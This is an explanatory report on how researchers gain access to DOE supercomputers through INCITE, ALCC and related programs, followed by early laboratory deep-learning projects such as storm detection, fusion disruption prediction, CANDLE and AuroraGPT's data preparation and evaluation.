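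A proposal goes through five steps:

1. The team applies between April and June. Its main document is up to 15 pages long and covers the scientific problem, the methods, and the runs it plans, with milestones for each year. The team has to show that it could not do the work on a smaller computer.
2. Outside scientists review the proposal anonymously. A lead reviewer and two others on a panel for that field assess it, and a separate panel on data and AI sometimes does so too. Potential impact counts most. The round for 2026 had 109 reviewers.
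3. Computing experts, mostly from the centers, check that the code can use the machine. They look for measurements of how its speed changes as it spreads over more nodes. An AI team can report training samples per second, and should discuss how its training settings affect the results at larger scale.
4. A committee of managers from Argonne and Oak Ridge chooses the winners, mainly from the reviewers' rankings. It can give a project less time than the team requested so that more projects get some.
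5. Winners hear in November and receive a budget of node-hours on a specific machine, which they can't transfer to another. An award lasts one to three years, but the team must pass a review to keep it each year.

Each project also gets a consultant from the center, usually someone with a PhD, who handles four or five projects at a time. The team uses its allotted hours by submitting jobs to the queue. If it falls far behind in using them, the center can give some to someone else. If it runs out early, its jobs can continue at a lower priority.

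INCITE teams must report every quarter and at the end of the year. The rules don't include a general duty to publish, but teams are expected to acknowledge the program in any papers they write. A company that wants to keep its results private can apply if it pays the full cost of the computing, according to INCITE's call for proposals.

### The other ways in

| Program | Share of Frontier and Aurora | Share of Berkeley's machine | Who decides |
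|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | None | Managers of the two centers, with DOE approval |
| ALCC | About 30% | 10% | DOE's computing research program, ASCR |
| Directors' time | 10% | 10% | Each center's managers |
| DOE Mission Science | None | 80% | Office of Science program managers |

DOE has more say over ALCC than over INCITE. ALCC is for high-risk research close to the department's mission, responses to national emergencies, and efforts to bring in new users. Outside experts and DOE managers both review the proposals, and the final choice also depends on the department's priorities, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. Applicants need existing research funding. In the latest round, they could ask for at most 2 million node-hours each on Frontier and Aurora. In July 2025, DOE awarded 56 projects more than 38 million node-hours, according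 to the DOE Office of Science's *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (2025).

Directors' time is the quickest way onto Frontier or Aurora because researchers can apply for it all year. These awards are small, typically less than 75,000 node-hours, according to INCITE. Many are for preparation. For example, a team that has never used Frontier can adapt its code there, measure how fast it runs, and include the results in an INCITE proposal. The centers also use this time for their own strategic projects.

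The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at Berkeley Lab, mainly serves scientists whom the Office of Science already funds. Each of the office's research programs has a pool of time on the Perlmutter supercomputer, which the program's managers divide up. Anyone may apply, but people with other funding have to show that their work interests one of the programs. NERSC also offers newcomers up to 250 node-hours on ordinary processors, according to its *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. That is enough time to learn the system, but it doesn't help with training a large model.

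### What an award is worth

Silvia Crivelli of Berkeley Lab received 200,000 node-hours on Frontier through INCITE to develop language models for public health surveillance, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program*. Each Frontier node has four GPUs, so the award comes to:

200,000 node-hours × 4 GPUs = 800,000 GPU-hours

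Running all of Frontier for about 20 hours uses 800,000 GPU-hours. Frontier's software counts each half of a GPU separately, which would double the figure to 1.6 million.

Cloud prices depend on the chip and the length of the contract, but at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, Crivelli's award would cost $1.6 million. INCITE's own valuation implies roughly $1 per GPU-hour, which would make the award worth about $800,000. Berrill and colleagues told applicants that an average award is "equivalent to several million dollars", and the 2026 awards on Frontier and Aurora total about 324 million GPU-hours, an average of 4.3 million for each of the 75 projects.

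Both figures are rough. Frontier's chips are several years old, and a customer renting newer ones would need fewer hours for the same training. But the price of a GPU-hour doesn't include the consultant's help.

The award of 800,000 GPU-hours is large by university standards. At the speeds Dash and colleagues measured on Frontier, it could train a model with 10 billion parameters on six or seven trillion tokens. A real project would train on fewer tokens, because researchers use part of any award for tests and failed runs.

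### Who wins, and how many projects use AI

For 2026, INCITE accepted 56 of 122 new proposals (46%) and renewed 19 of 20 existing projects. Reviewers judged 88% of all the proposals, or about 125, to be good enough for an award. Only 75 received one, so about 50 proposals that met the standard were turned down.

Competition for INCITE awards has increased. The program also made 75 awards for 2024, but from only 108 proposals, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. Counting renewals, the share of proposals that won fell from 69% for 2024 to 53% two years later.

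| Machine | Node-hours requested for 2026 | Node-hours awarded | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 780,000 |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 150,000 |

INCITE had less time to award on Aurora than on Frontier, even though Aurora has more nodes. If the awards were 60% of the available time on each machine, the centers planned to allocate about 71% of the node-hours that Frontier could theoretically supply in a year, but only about 52% of Aurora's. Every supercomputer needs some time for maintenance and repairs, but Aurora's larger unallocated share may be due to its difficult start.

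Allen and colleagues counted ten AI projects out of 34 on Aurora in 2025, but it's harder to tell how the share has changed since then. INCITE (2025) highlighted ten projects when it announced the 2026 awards, and five were built around AI. One, at the University of Michigan, received a million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for materials, and another will design proteins from instructions in ordinary language. But press offices choose highlights to attract attention, and AI was the obvious choice in 2025, so these five don't show that the overall share rose.

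AI projects are also hard to separate from simulation projects. In the INCITE (2026) project list, one project has 1.2 million node-hours on Aurora to calculate the rates of chemical reactions, partly because chemists lack the accurate data they need to train AI models. Another will use AI to control simulations of underground geothermal energy. A count of AI projects could include or exclude either one, and that choice would change the trend.

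### How well this works as public access to AI

INCITE is unusually open for a program that gives away so much computing. A team from Sorbonne University in Paris and the drug company Qubit Pharmaceuticals won 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora for 2026 to train a model that predicts how drugs bind to RNA. Type One Energy, a fusion company, won 1.1 million on Frontier. Few universities could buy this much computing. Independent scientists judge whether a project deserves the time, whereas an AI company that donates computing can choose projects that suit its business.

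The yearly cycle is slow for AI. A team that applied by 15 June 2026 could start on 1 February 2027, seven and a half months later. A team that had its idea a week after the deadline would have to wait for the next call and probably could not start until early 2028. Reviewers also expect a detailed plan with milestones, which is reasonable for a simulation of a star but awkward for an AI model whose best design may change before the award begins. Directors' time avoids the wait, but only for smaller projects.

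An award does not reserve nodes, so researchers face further delay in the queues. Those who want to try an idea, look at the result and try again may get more done on a few GPUs of their own. INCITE has begun asking applicants whether they need real-time or on-demand service, which gives the centers a count of those who do.

INCITE dropped Polaris, its only machine with Nvidia GPUs, from the 2027 round, so new projects must use AMD or Intel chips. Polaris was the most oversubscribed of the three INCITE machines in 2026, with requests for 2.8 times the time available, partly because INCITE steered urgent and data-heavy projects to it. Researchers can still use Nvidia chips on Perlmutter, but most of its time goes to science that DOE supports.

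The application favors people who already know supercomputers. Applicants need measurements of their code's speed across many nodes, a plan for moving and storing data, and a reason a smaller machine would not do. INCITE suggests other programs for most requests below a fifth of the average award, which for Frontier in 2026 was roughly 160,000 node-hours. A graduate student who wants eight GPUs for a month needs about 1,500 node-hours, which is too small a request for INCITE.

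DOE has several remedies for this:

- INCITE reserves 10% of its time for people within ten years of their PhD who have not led an INCITE project before. In 2026 they received 16%.
- Applicants can ask for access to Argonne's AI Testbed along with their supercomputer time.
- Oak Ridge offered some teams help from its staff and from AMD and HPE in moving their codes to Discovery. insideHPC's *OLCF Issues Call for Mod/Sim Proposals for Next-Gen ‘Discovery’ Supercomputer* (2026) invited even programs that make little use of GPUs. This help was for modeling and simulation, so it does little for AI groups.
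- In 2026 NERSC opened a separate call for AI projects, with initial awards of up to 10,000 node-hours on Perlmutter. Each node has four Nvidia A100 GPUs, so a project could get 40,000 GPU-hours. Newcomers could apply, and NERSC reviewed proposals as they arrived.

NERSC's call for proposals suits AI researchers best because it offers familiar chips and has no yearly deadline. Applicants still need a working proof of concept and expertise in deep learning, and NERSC staff generally don't help develop models.

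DOE also contributed to the National AI Research Resource pilot, which was designed for a wider group of AI researchers. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024 to give American researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models from government and industry. DOE offered time on Summit at Oak Ridge and on Argonne's AI Testbed. Summit's Nvidia GPUs suited newcomers, but the machine was near the end of its life, and Oak Ridge shut it down in late 2024. DOE's contribution did not center on its exascale machines, so the pilot did little to change who could use them.

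### Access rules since the Genesis order

Around the time of the Genesis order, but for unrelated reasons, ALCC replaced its two-stage application with a single proposal and began allowing awards of up to three years. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) appeared on 21 November 2025, three days before President Trump signed the order.

ALCC also became stricter about unused time. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used less than 10% of its hours by 1 November 2026 would lose 25% of its remaining hours, and one that had used between 10% and 25% would lose 15%. This frees time for others, but it could hurt an AI team that spends months preparing data and then needs most of its hours for one long training run.

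INCITE stayed much the same after the Genesis Mission order. Its call for 2027, issued more than four months later, still covered up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora and was open to researchers abroad.

The larger change is a new way to get computing time, alongside the existing ones. DOE is building the American Science Cloud to connect the computing centers, laboratory data and AI models, as part of the platform that the Genesis order requires. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) shows the system with its own layer for access and allocations on top of the existing centers. Users could eventually sign in once and run work at several laboratories. By May 2026 the system could already send jobs to Argonne, Oak Ridge and NERSC, according to Childers's *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (2026).

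So far, access to American Science Cloud has been much more limited than access through INCITE. In May, only people at DOE laboratories could use it. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* later limited new access to teams with a first-phase Genesis award and separate approval to use the system's AI models. Those awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and applicants have to address one of the topics DOE chose. Researchers working on other subjects still have to apply through INCITE or one of the older programs and wait in the queue.

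## Deep learning projects before language models

For several years before language models became a priority, researchers used DOE's supercomputers for *deep learning*, which means training neural networks with many layers. Each early project used it for one narrow task, such as finding storms in climate data or predicting how a drug would affect tumor cells. Most projects met their computing goals, but their scientific results were more uneven and depended heavily on where the training data came from.

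### Finding storms in climate simulations

Scientists use climate simulations to study whether there will be more hurricanes by 2100, for example, or whether atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air that can cause floods) will reach California more often. These simulations produce far more data than people can look through. Older software found storms using fixed thresholds, but scientists don't agree on a definition for many kinds of extreme weather. *Application of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Detecting Extreme Weather* (2016) proposed using neural networks to avoid these subjective thresholds. *Deep Learning at 15PF* (2017) described training a network to draw boxes around storms, using about 9,600 nodes of Berkeley's Cori supercomputer.

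In 2018, a team from Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and Nvidia tried to train a neural network to classify every point on the map as part of a tropical cyclone, part of an atmospheric river, or background. Kurth, Treichler and colleagues (2018) explained the project to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) in *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*. The team had about 63,000 snapshots from a climate simulation. Marking the storms by hand would have taken too long, so software labeled them using the same kind of rules that the network was supposed to improve on. For atmospheric rivers, it calculated the flow of water vapor, kept the top 5% of values, and picked out long, narrow regions.

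The larger of the team's two networks had 66 layers and 43.7 million parameters. Training it on 27,360 GPUs, nearly all of Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer, caused two main problems:

- **Reading the data:** The GPUs needed 3.8 terabytes of data a second, but the shared file system could supply only about 0.4. The team copied about 1,500 snapshots to fast storage inside each node before training began.
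- **Combining the results:** After each step, the GPUs had to average their adjustments to the network. The standard software had one process coordinate all the others. The team arranged the processes in a tree so that no single one had to handle every message, and let GPUs start the next step before the averaging finished.

The run on Summit sustained 0.999 exaflops and peaked at 1.13, four years before Oak Ridge unveiled Frontier. It used 16-bit operations, so it did not make Summit an exascale machine by the usual 64-bit standard. The sustained speed was about 29% of Summit's theoretical 16-bit maximum. Berkeley Lab (2018) announced that the team shared the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, with a group led by Oak Ridge.

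The network's accuracy was less impressive. Background made up more than 95% of the map, so a network that never found a storm would still have been right at most points. The team instead measured how well the predicted storms overlapped with the labeled ones:

overlap score = area in both ÷ area in either

The best score was about 73%, but it fell to about 55% when the team trained with more than 1,500 snapshots at each step, which it had to do to use so many GPUs. Both scores measure only agreement with the rule-based labels. The organizers of the 2019 town halls noted in the Department of Energy slides that the network drew smoother outlines than the rules did, but smoother outlines aren't necessarily more accurate.

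The network later became a standard test for supercomputers. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) includes a version called DeepCAM, with a new design for the part that analyzes the image and a different training method. Engineers use it to compare how well machines handle scientific AI, a very different purpose from the original research questions about hurricanes.

### Replacing part of a simulation

In the storm project, the network analyzed a simulation's output, whereas a surrogate model replaces the simulation or a slow part of it. Scientists check a surrogate by comparing its predictions with simulation runs kept out of the training data, and they run more simulations where the training data are sparse.

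Sparse training data are a problem because a network will produce an answer for any input, even one very different from its training examples. One common check is to train several networks on the same data. If the networks disagree about an input, the scientists probably need to run more simulations near it. But checking networks against the simulation cannot reveal errors in the simulation itself.

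Molecular dynamics is a good use for surrogates because calculating the forces on the atoms takes most of the computing time. The most accurate programs calculate these forces from quantum mechanics at every step, usually with an approximation called density functional theory (DFT). The computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Pushing the limit of molecular dynamics with ab initio accuracy* that the fastest supercomputer became about 550 times faster between 2006 and 2019, while the largest of these simulations grew only about eightfold. Under the cube rule, a simulation eight times larger needs 512 times as much computation, which is close to the increase in speed.

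Jia and colleagues trained a network on DFT results and used it to calculate the forces. For each atom *i*, the network takes the positions of the neighboring atoms and predicts an energy *E<sub>i</sub>*. The total energy is the sum:

*E* = *E*<sub>1</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub> + … + *E<sub>N</sub>*

The force on an atom depends on how quickly the energy *E* changes as the atom moves. For each atom, the network uses only neighbors within a fixed distance, 8 ten-billionths of a meter for copper, so simulating twice as many atoms takes about twice as much computation. The network also gives the same energy if the whole group of atoms rotates, as the laws of physics require.

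Running on nearly all of Summit, the program simulated 127 million copper atoms and took 8.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> seconds per atom per step in 64-bit arithmetic. In 2019, a DFT program on the same machine took 0.065 seconds per atom per step, about 80 million times as long. The comparison is rough because the DFT program simulated about 11,000 magnesium atoms, and the network's figure excludes the time spent producing its training data.

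On 100 arrangements of water molecules, the network's energies differed from the DFT values by 0.0012 electronvolts per molecule, far below the 0.04 that chemists usually consider accurate enough. Using mostly 16-bit arithmetic tripled the error to 0.0036 but made the water simulation 2.6 times faster. The speed tests simulated only 500 steps, or half a trillionth of a second for copper, so they demonstrated the method without answering a question about copper.

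DOE's main contribution was the computer. Jia and colleagues worked mostly at Princeton, the University of California, Berkeley, and institutions in Beijing, and only one of the eight researchers also had a post at Berkeley Lab. *86 PFLOPS Deep Potential Molecular Dynamics simulation of 100 million atoms* (2020), an earlier account of the work, lists Chinese and American funding, including a DOE grant.

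Of the early uses of deep learning, models that learned the forces between atoms probably produced the clearest scientific benefits. Researchers used them to study how water behaves on titanium dioxide and how aluminum alloys gain strength. ECP's fusion team later used similar models for its tungsten simulations on Frontier.

### ExaLearn

ECP set up ExaLearn in 2018 to develop machine learning methods that many of its applications could share. Frank Alexander of Brookhaven led the center, which involved eight national laboratories. The Exascale Computing Project describes three kinds of problem that it worked on besides surrogates:

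- **Inverse problems:** work backward from a measurement to what caused it.
- **Control:** learn which action to take next, such as which experiment to run.
- **Design:** find a structure with the desired properties.

Cosmology, which needs many slow simulations, was an early test for the surrogates. A poster by ExaLearn described plans to add one of its cosmology models to Livermore's software for training neural networks, and to try a related method on simulations of combustion and stars.

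According to Berkeley Lab, ExaLearn aimed to build a lasting software framework that scientists in any field could use. This was sensible because separate teams were solving the same technical problems. But the center was tied to the Exascale Computing Project's schedule and wound down with it, just as demand for shared AI tools was growing.

### Predicting disruptions in fusion experiments

A neural network is much harder to train when no simulation can supply the right answers. Fusion researchers have this problem with disruptions, sudden plasma instabilities that can damage a tokamak. An accurate simulation would have to cover too many physical processes, from very small and fast to large and slow.

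ITER will need about 30 milliseconds of warning before a disruption to limit the damage by injecting gas or frozen pellets. It can't tolerate more than a few disruptions, so it can't produce thousands of training examples. A predictor for ITER therefore has to learn mostly from other tokamaks.

*Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning* (Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang, 2019) used records of about 9,000 experiments from two machines, the DOE facility DIII-D and the larger Joint European Torus (JET). The records included the plasma's current, density and radiated power. DIII-D's heating power was recorded in megawatts for earlier experiments and in kilowatts for later ones. The researchers did not correct this, so the earlier experiments seemed to have almost no heating.

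The network takes in new measurements every millisecond. Some of its layers condense temperature and density readings taken from the center of the plasma to its edge, and others retain information from earlier in the experiment. The network outputs a single number, which triggers an alarm if it passes a chosen threshold. The researchers used Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer to train 100 versions with different settings at once, each on 100 GPUs, and found the best one in about half an hour.

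A lower threshold catches more disruptions but causes more false alarms. The researchers scored each method across all thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Training data | Test data | Best older method | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D | DIII-D | 0.937 | 0.922 |
| JET, before a new inner wall | JET, with the new wall | 0.893 | 0.952 |
| JET | DIII-D | 0.636 | 0.761 |
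| DIII-D | JET | 0.616 | 0.836 |
| DIII-D and 21 JET experiments | JET | 0.851 | 0.911 |

The older method, which combines many simple decision trees, was slightly better when the training and test data both came from DIII-D. Deep learning was much better when trained on one machine and tested on another, which is the ability ITER needs. Adding just 21 experiments from JET to the training data, five of them with disruptions, helped both methods a lot.

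The older method's disadvantages in this test may explain part of the gap. It received only summaries of the previous 32 milliseconds and trained on a random sample of the data, because it could not use a supercomputer as efficiently.

All of these tests used data from past experiments. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues wrote that only live use in a tokamak could show how good a predictor is. Kates-Harbeck told Harvard University (2019) that stopping an experiment just before a disruption was "a rather crude approach", and that the next step was to control the plasma and avoid disruptions altogether. In 2023, DOE's planners were still calling for more testing of AI for this purpose.

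Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory helped fund the project with discretionary (LDRD) money, a typical use of such funds. A DOE graduate fellowship supported Kates-Harbeck.

### CANDLE and the cancer projects

In 2016 DOE and the National Cancer Institute started three projects together. The first simulated RAS, a protein mutated in about 30% of cancers. The second predicted how tumors respond to drugs, and the third extracted information from patient records. The Exascale Computing Project (ECP) paid for CANDLE, the CANcer Distributed Learning Environment, to provide deep learning software for all three.

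CANDLE was mainly used to find good settings for a neural network, such as the number of layers and how fast it learns. Nobody can reliably calculate the best settings in advance, so researchers train many versions and compare them. CANDLE spread this work across a supercomputer and tested more than 20,000 models in a single run, according to *AI Meets Exascale Computing*. The team had to build many of its own tools because the existing ones suited cloud services or single workstations, a staff member said in the Exascale Computing Project's *Revisiting the CANcer Distributed Learning Environment (CANDLE) Project*.

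One of its best-known models, Uno, predicts how tumor cells will grow when exposed to one or two drugs. It uses measurements of the cells' genes and a description of each drug's chemistry. The team combined data from several older studies because none was big enough alone. Uno and a program for patient records together ran 264 times as fast on Frontier as on Titan, exceeding the target of 50 times, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Providing deep learning capabilities for DOE-NCI projects fighting cancer*.

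The speed-up did not make the predictions more accurate, and the data seriously limited their accuracy. *A cross-study analysis of drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (Xia, Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared studies that had tested the same drugs on the same types of cells. It measured how well they agreed using R², which is 1 when one study's results exactly predict another's and 0 when they do no better than guessing the average. Results from the CTRP study predicted those of a second study with an R² of 0.59, but those of a third with only 0.30. The third study had used a different chemical test to count living cells, which seemed to explain most of the difference.

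A network trained on one study is unlikely to predict another accurately if laboratories get such different results for the same drug and cells. Of the models Xia and colleagues tried, a deep network still did best across studies. They concluded that testing a wider variety of drugs would improve predictions more than testing more kinds of tumor.

Later comparisons were also disappointing. In *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025) tested Uno and five other models on data from five drug studies. All the data came from cells grown in laboratories, whose responses are easier to predict than those of tumors in patients. Even so, the models were substantially less accurate on studies they had not been trained on, and no model was best on every dataset. *UNNT*, a separate comparison, found that a method based on decision trees beat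 one of CANDLE's earlier drug-response networks.

By then, other groups had published more than 100 models for predicting drug response. DOE's drug-response team moved from building its own models to comparing existing ones, in a project called IMPROVE. With so many already available, this was probably more useful than building another.

The patient records project, MOSSAIC, got much closer to everyday use. Cancer registries collect pathology reports and assign codes for each tumor's type and location, and the resulting national statistics can lag by about two years. By 2023, registries covering about 31% of the US population were using the project's model, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Subcommittee Report on the DOE-NCI Collaboration* (2023). The model coded between 23% and 27% of reports automatically, with over 98% accuracy. It also estimates the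 uncertainty of its results, and people coded the reports where that uncertainty was too high.

ASCAC's reviewers also praised the RAS simulations but thought it was still unclear whether they would help develop treatments. ECP's funding for CANDLE ended in December 2023. People had downloaded CANDLE's software and data tens of thousands of times, but the team didn't have clear figures on how many people used them. AMD, Intel, Cerebras and other companies used CANDLE's programs to test AI hardware, much as engineers used the storm network.

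### From one task to many

The storm, fusion and drug-response networks each did one job, so a team that wanted to predict something else needed new labels, a new network and often new software. The projects also used more outside data than the later emphasis on DOE's own datasets might suggest. Simulations supplied the data for the storms and the atomic forces, but many of the fusion records came from Europe, and much of the drug data came from companies and research institutes. Scientists could generate more examples by running more simulations, but for fusion and cancer they were limited to experiments that others had run.

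Using language models could avoid some of this work, partly because developers can train them on unlabeled text. In fall 2020, the CANDLE team agreed with ASCR to explore language models for science as an extra goal and joined ExaLearn to build the software. The teams ran models on Frontier and on prototype hardware for Aurora before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CANDLE researchers also contributed to GenSLMs, a family of models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text.

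## Foundation models built at the laboratories

Starting in 2022, scientists at the national laboratories and their partners published foundation models. Argonne hoped that AuroraGPT, a language model trained mainly on text, would become a general assistant for researchers. Other teams trained models on genomes, proteins and weather records. The AuroraGPT project produced useful software but only small models, while Argonne's weather model was competitive with leading forecasting systems.

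### The plan for AuroraGPT

Argonne National Laboratory started AuroraGPT in March 2024 and named it after its new supercomputer, Aurora. The laboratory's *Project Overview* traces the idea to DOE's second round of planning. Rick Stevens led the project, which was divided among eight working groups. Argonne funded it as its own experiment, using Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) money.

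That same month Ian Foster, another of the project's leaders, explained why Argonne wanted its own model. Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility describe a program that studied peptides, short chains of amino acids that sometimes kill microbes. The program fetched abstracts from a medical database and used ChatGPT to identify which organism a peptide acts on. Foster wanted to send millions of requests to a model with deeper knowledge of such subjects.

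Argonne planned a series of models with 7, 70, 200 and 1,000 billion parameters. It would begin with text, add other data such as images and equations in 2024 and 2025, and build advanced scientific models in 2025 and 2026.

### Preparing the data

The project collected general web text, papers and records from scientific databases. The papers numbered about 100 million, according to September 2025 slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. For general text, Argonne relied on open collections such as Dolma, which it counted as two trillion tokens. *AdaParse* (Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 70 billion of Dolma's tokens come from scientific sources, and that the two main open collections of papers lacked as many as 80% of the documents from publishers such as the Association for Computing Machinery. Building a model with much more scientific knowledge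 than its competitors would require text missing from those collections.

Most papers come as PDFs, a format designed for displaying pages rather than for helping computers read them. Programs that extract the text, called parsers, can scramble words, corrupt chemical formulas or drop whole pages. A two-letter error can turn "hyperthyroidism" into "hypothyroidism", which needs the opposite treatment. The better parsers use AI to read an image of each page, but they handle only one or two PDFs a second on a node with four Nvidia A100 GPUs. At that rate, 100 million papers would take between 14,000 and 28,000 node-hours.

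Siebenschuh and colleagues, from Argonne and the University of Chicago, built AdaParse to save the slow parsers for the documents that need them:

1. A fast parser extracts the text of the first page.
2. A small language model uses that text to predict how accurately each parser would read the whole document.
3. The system chooses a parser for each document while keeping the total computing time within a limit.

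Scientists also picked which parsers' results they preferred, and the team used their choices to improve the predictions. On 1,000 scientific documents, AdaParse was 17 times as fast as leading parsers and 0.2% more accurate. But common accuracy scores can miss serious mistakes. The team showed that a nonsensical sentence about gravity could score 0.82 out of 1 on one of them because it reused most of the right words.

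The next problem was duplicates, which waste computing time and encourage a model to memorize text. A paper may appear both as a preprint and as a journal article, with small differences, so looking for identical files isn't enough. The usual method, MinHashLSH, treats each document as a set of short phrases and estimates the similarity of two documents:

*J* = phrases in both ÷ phrases in either

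The program gives every phrase a random number and keeps the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability *J*. The program repeats this many times with new random numbers, then divides each document's results into *b* bands of *r* numbers. It treats two documents as duplicates if they match exactly in at least one band, which happens with probability:

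1 − (1 − *J<sup>r</sup>*)*<sup>b</sup>*

With 20 bands of five numbers, for example, documents that share 80% of their phrases match 99.96% of the time, while documents that share 30% match about 5% of the time.

MinHashLSH stores every document's bands in an index, which would take up 277 terabytes for five billion documents. In *LSHBloom*, Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024) replaced the index with Bloom filters, which are long rows of bits that all start at 0. The program converts each band into several positions in a row and sets those bits to 1. If all the positions for a new document's band already contain 1, the program treats the band as a repeat. Occasionally earlier documents have set those bits by coincidence, and the program discards an original paper. The team can calculate an upper limit on how often this happens. On 39 million papers, LSHBloom was 12 times as fast as MinHashLSH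 and used one-eighteenth of the disk space, with almost the same accuracy.

Finally, the team needed to turn database records, such as those for chemical compounds, into text. Filling in the same template for every record produced huge numbers of nearly identical sentences, so the team instead had a language model describe each record and told it to stick closely to the facts and consider every field. The instructions also had to specify the reader, because a virologist and a geneticist would want different details from the same data. This stage is the hardest to check, since a model can write a fluent description with a wrong number in it.

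### Training and adapting the model

Argonne trained a model with seven billion parameters on two trillion tokens. The training curve in slides by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility comes from a run on 64 nodes, or 0.6% of Aurora. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

In slides, Foster assumed that training would sustain about 72 trillion operations a second on each half of an Aurora GPU. At that speed, training on 64 nodes would take about 18 days. The training data was probably mostly Dolma, because the token counts match. If so, less than 4% of it was scientific text.

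By December 2025 the team had also trained a model with two billion parameters on seven trillion tokens, using 256 nodes for one run and 520 for another. A smaller model takes less computation to use, and longer training partly makes up for its size. The project had moved to more nodes and more data, but each run needed the same 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations as the earlier model.

A newly trained language model only continues a piece of text, so developers adapt it to answer questions. Argonne's team used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of answers to the same question so that it favors the better one. The team tested general collections of such examples on a Llama model, but the team had no conversations about science. It hoped to collect some at the AI Jam, a February 2025 event where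 laboratory scientists tested commercial models.

### How Argonne evaluates scientific assistants

To find out whether language models can help with research, Argonne developed a method called EAIRA. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, combined four kinds of test because each misses something:

- **Multiple-choice questions** quickly measure how much a model knows, and a computer can mark them. They say little about whether it can plan an experiment.
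- **Open questions** require a full answer or a working program. One set, SciCode, has 80 research problems divided into 338 smaller ones, with automatic tests for the code.
- **Lab-style experiments** follow a scientist who uses a model on a real problem and examines each response in detail. They are realistic but slow.
- **Field-style experiments** collect sessions from many researchers and look for common weaknesses. The results cover more subjects in less detail.

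One multiple-choice test in EAIRA shows how quickly such tests go out of date. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote its 4,425 questions from 885 astronomy review articles, and people checked 200 of the questions. In *AstroMLab 1* (2024), the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 85% correctly. By September 2025, Argonne considered the test almost useless for telling the best models apart.

The test was still hard for small models. Among those with seven or eight billion parameters, the original Mistral 7B scored 48.1% and Llama 3 8B scored 72.9%, so size alone is a poor guide to how AuroraGPT would do. Argonne planned to use EAIRA to compare AuroraGPT with other models, but its presentations and case study give no benchmark scores, though they show training curves, which measure how well the model predicts text. Without scores, there is no good evidence that AuroraGPT knows more science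 than a free model of the same size.

### From a trillion parameters to seven billion

*The GPT to rule them all*, a TechRadar article by Afifi-Sabet, presented an ambition as a training run in progress. Afifi-Sabet reported that scientists were already training a trillion-parameter "ScienceGPT" on Aurora, that tests used 64 nodes, and that training was limited to 256. Training a trillion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would take about 143 times as much arithmetic as training the finished AuroraGPT model. At the speed in Foster's slides, that would take almost seven years on 64 nodes, or about 20 months on 256.

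Argonne's later plan was smaller. In its application for INCITE time, the team proposed models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. The largest language model Argonne has described as finished in its accounts of the project has 7 billion parameters.

The project had not finished a 70-billion-parameter model by the end of 2025, partly because of Aurora's delays. Argonne's training team also listed unstable networks and file systems among the problems of using 10,000 nodes. But the seven-billion-parameter run needed only 64 nodes, so these problems don't fully explain why the larger model was unfinished. Bigger runs would also have needed much more computing time, which LDRD money for staff and software could not replace.

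AuroraGPT was still available in 2026 through Argonne's inference service. ExecutiveGov's *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* lists it alongside Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Researchers at eight other national laboratories can use the service, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). By September 2025 the service had processed more than 8.7 million requests, but that total covers about 30 models and doesn't show how many people chose AuroraGPT.

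The Department of Energy (DOE) turned to a company, Arcee AI, for its next general science model. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, which the project's website describes as DOE's first open-weight model for scientific research, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* explains that the company leads the model's development while laboratory scientists supply reviewed material. According to DOE, Arcee already had a model with 400 billion parameters. The laboratories' new role is closer to Argonne's work preparing papers and testing models than to its work training them.

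### Models of genes and proteins

The first paper on GenSLMs, the genetic models that CANDLE researchers helped build, dates from October 2022, according to *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024). The researchers wanted a faster way to recognize dangerous new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

Cells read DNA's four chemical letters in groups of three, called codons, when they make proteins. GenSLMs uses the 64 possible codons as its tokens. Several codons can stand for the same amino acid, so codon tokens preserve small genetic changes that leave the protein unchanged. A model trained only on protein sequences could not detect these changes.

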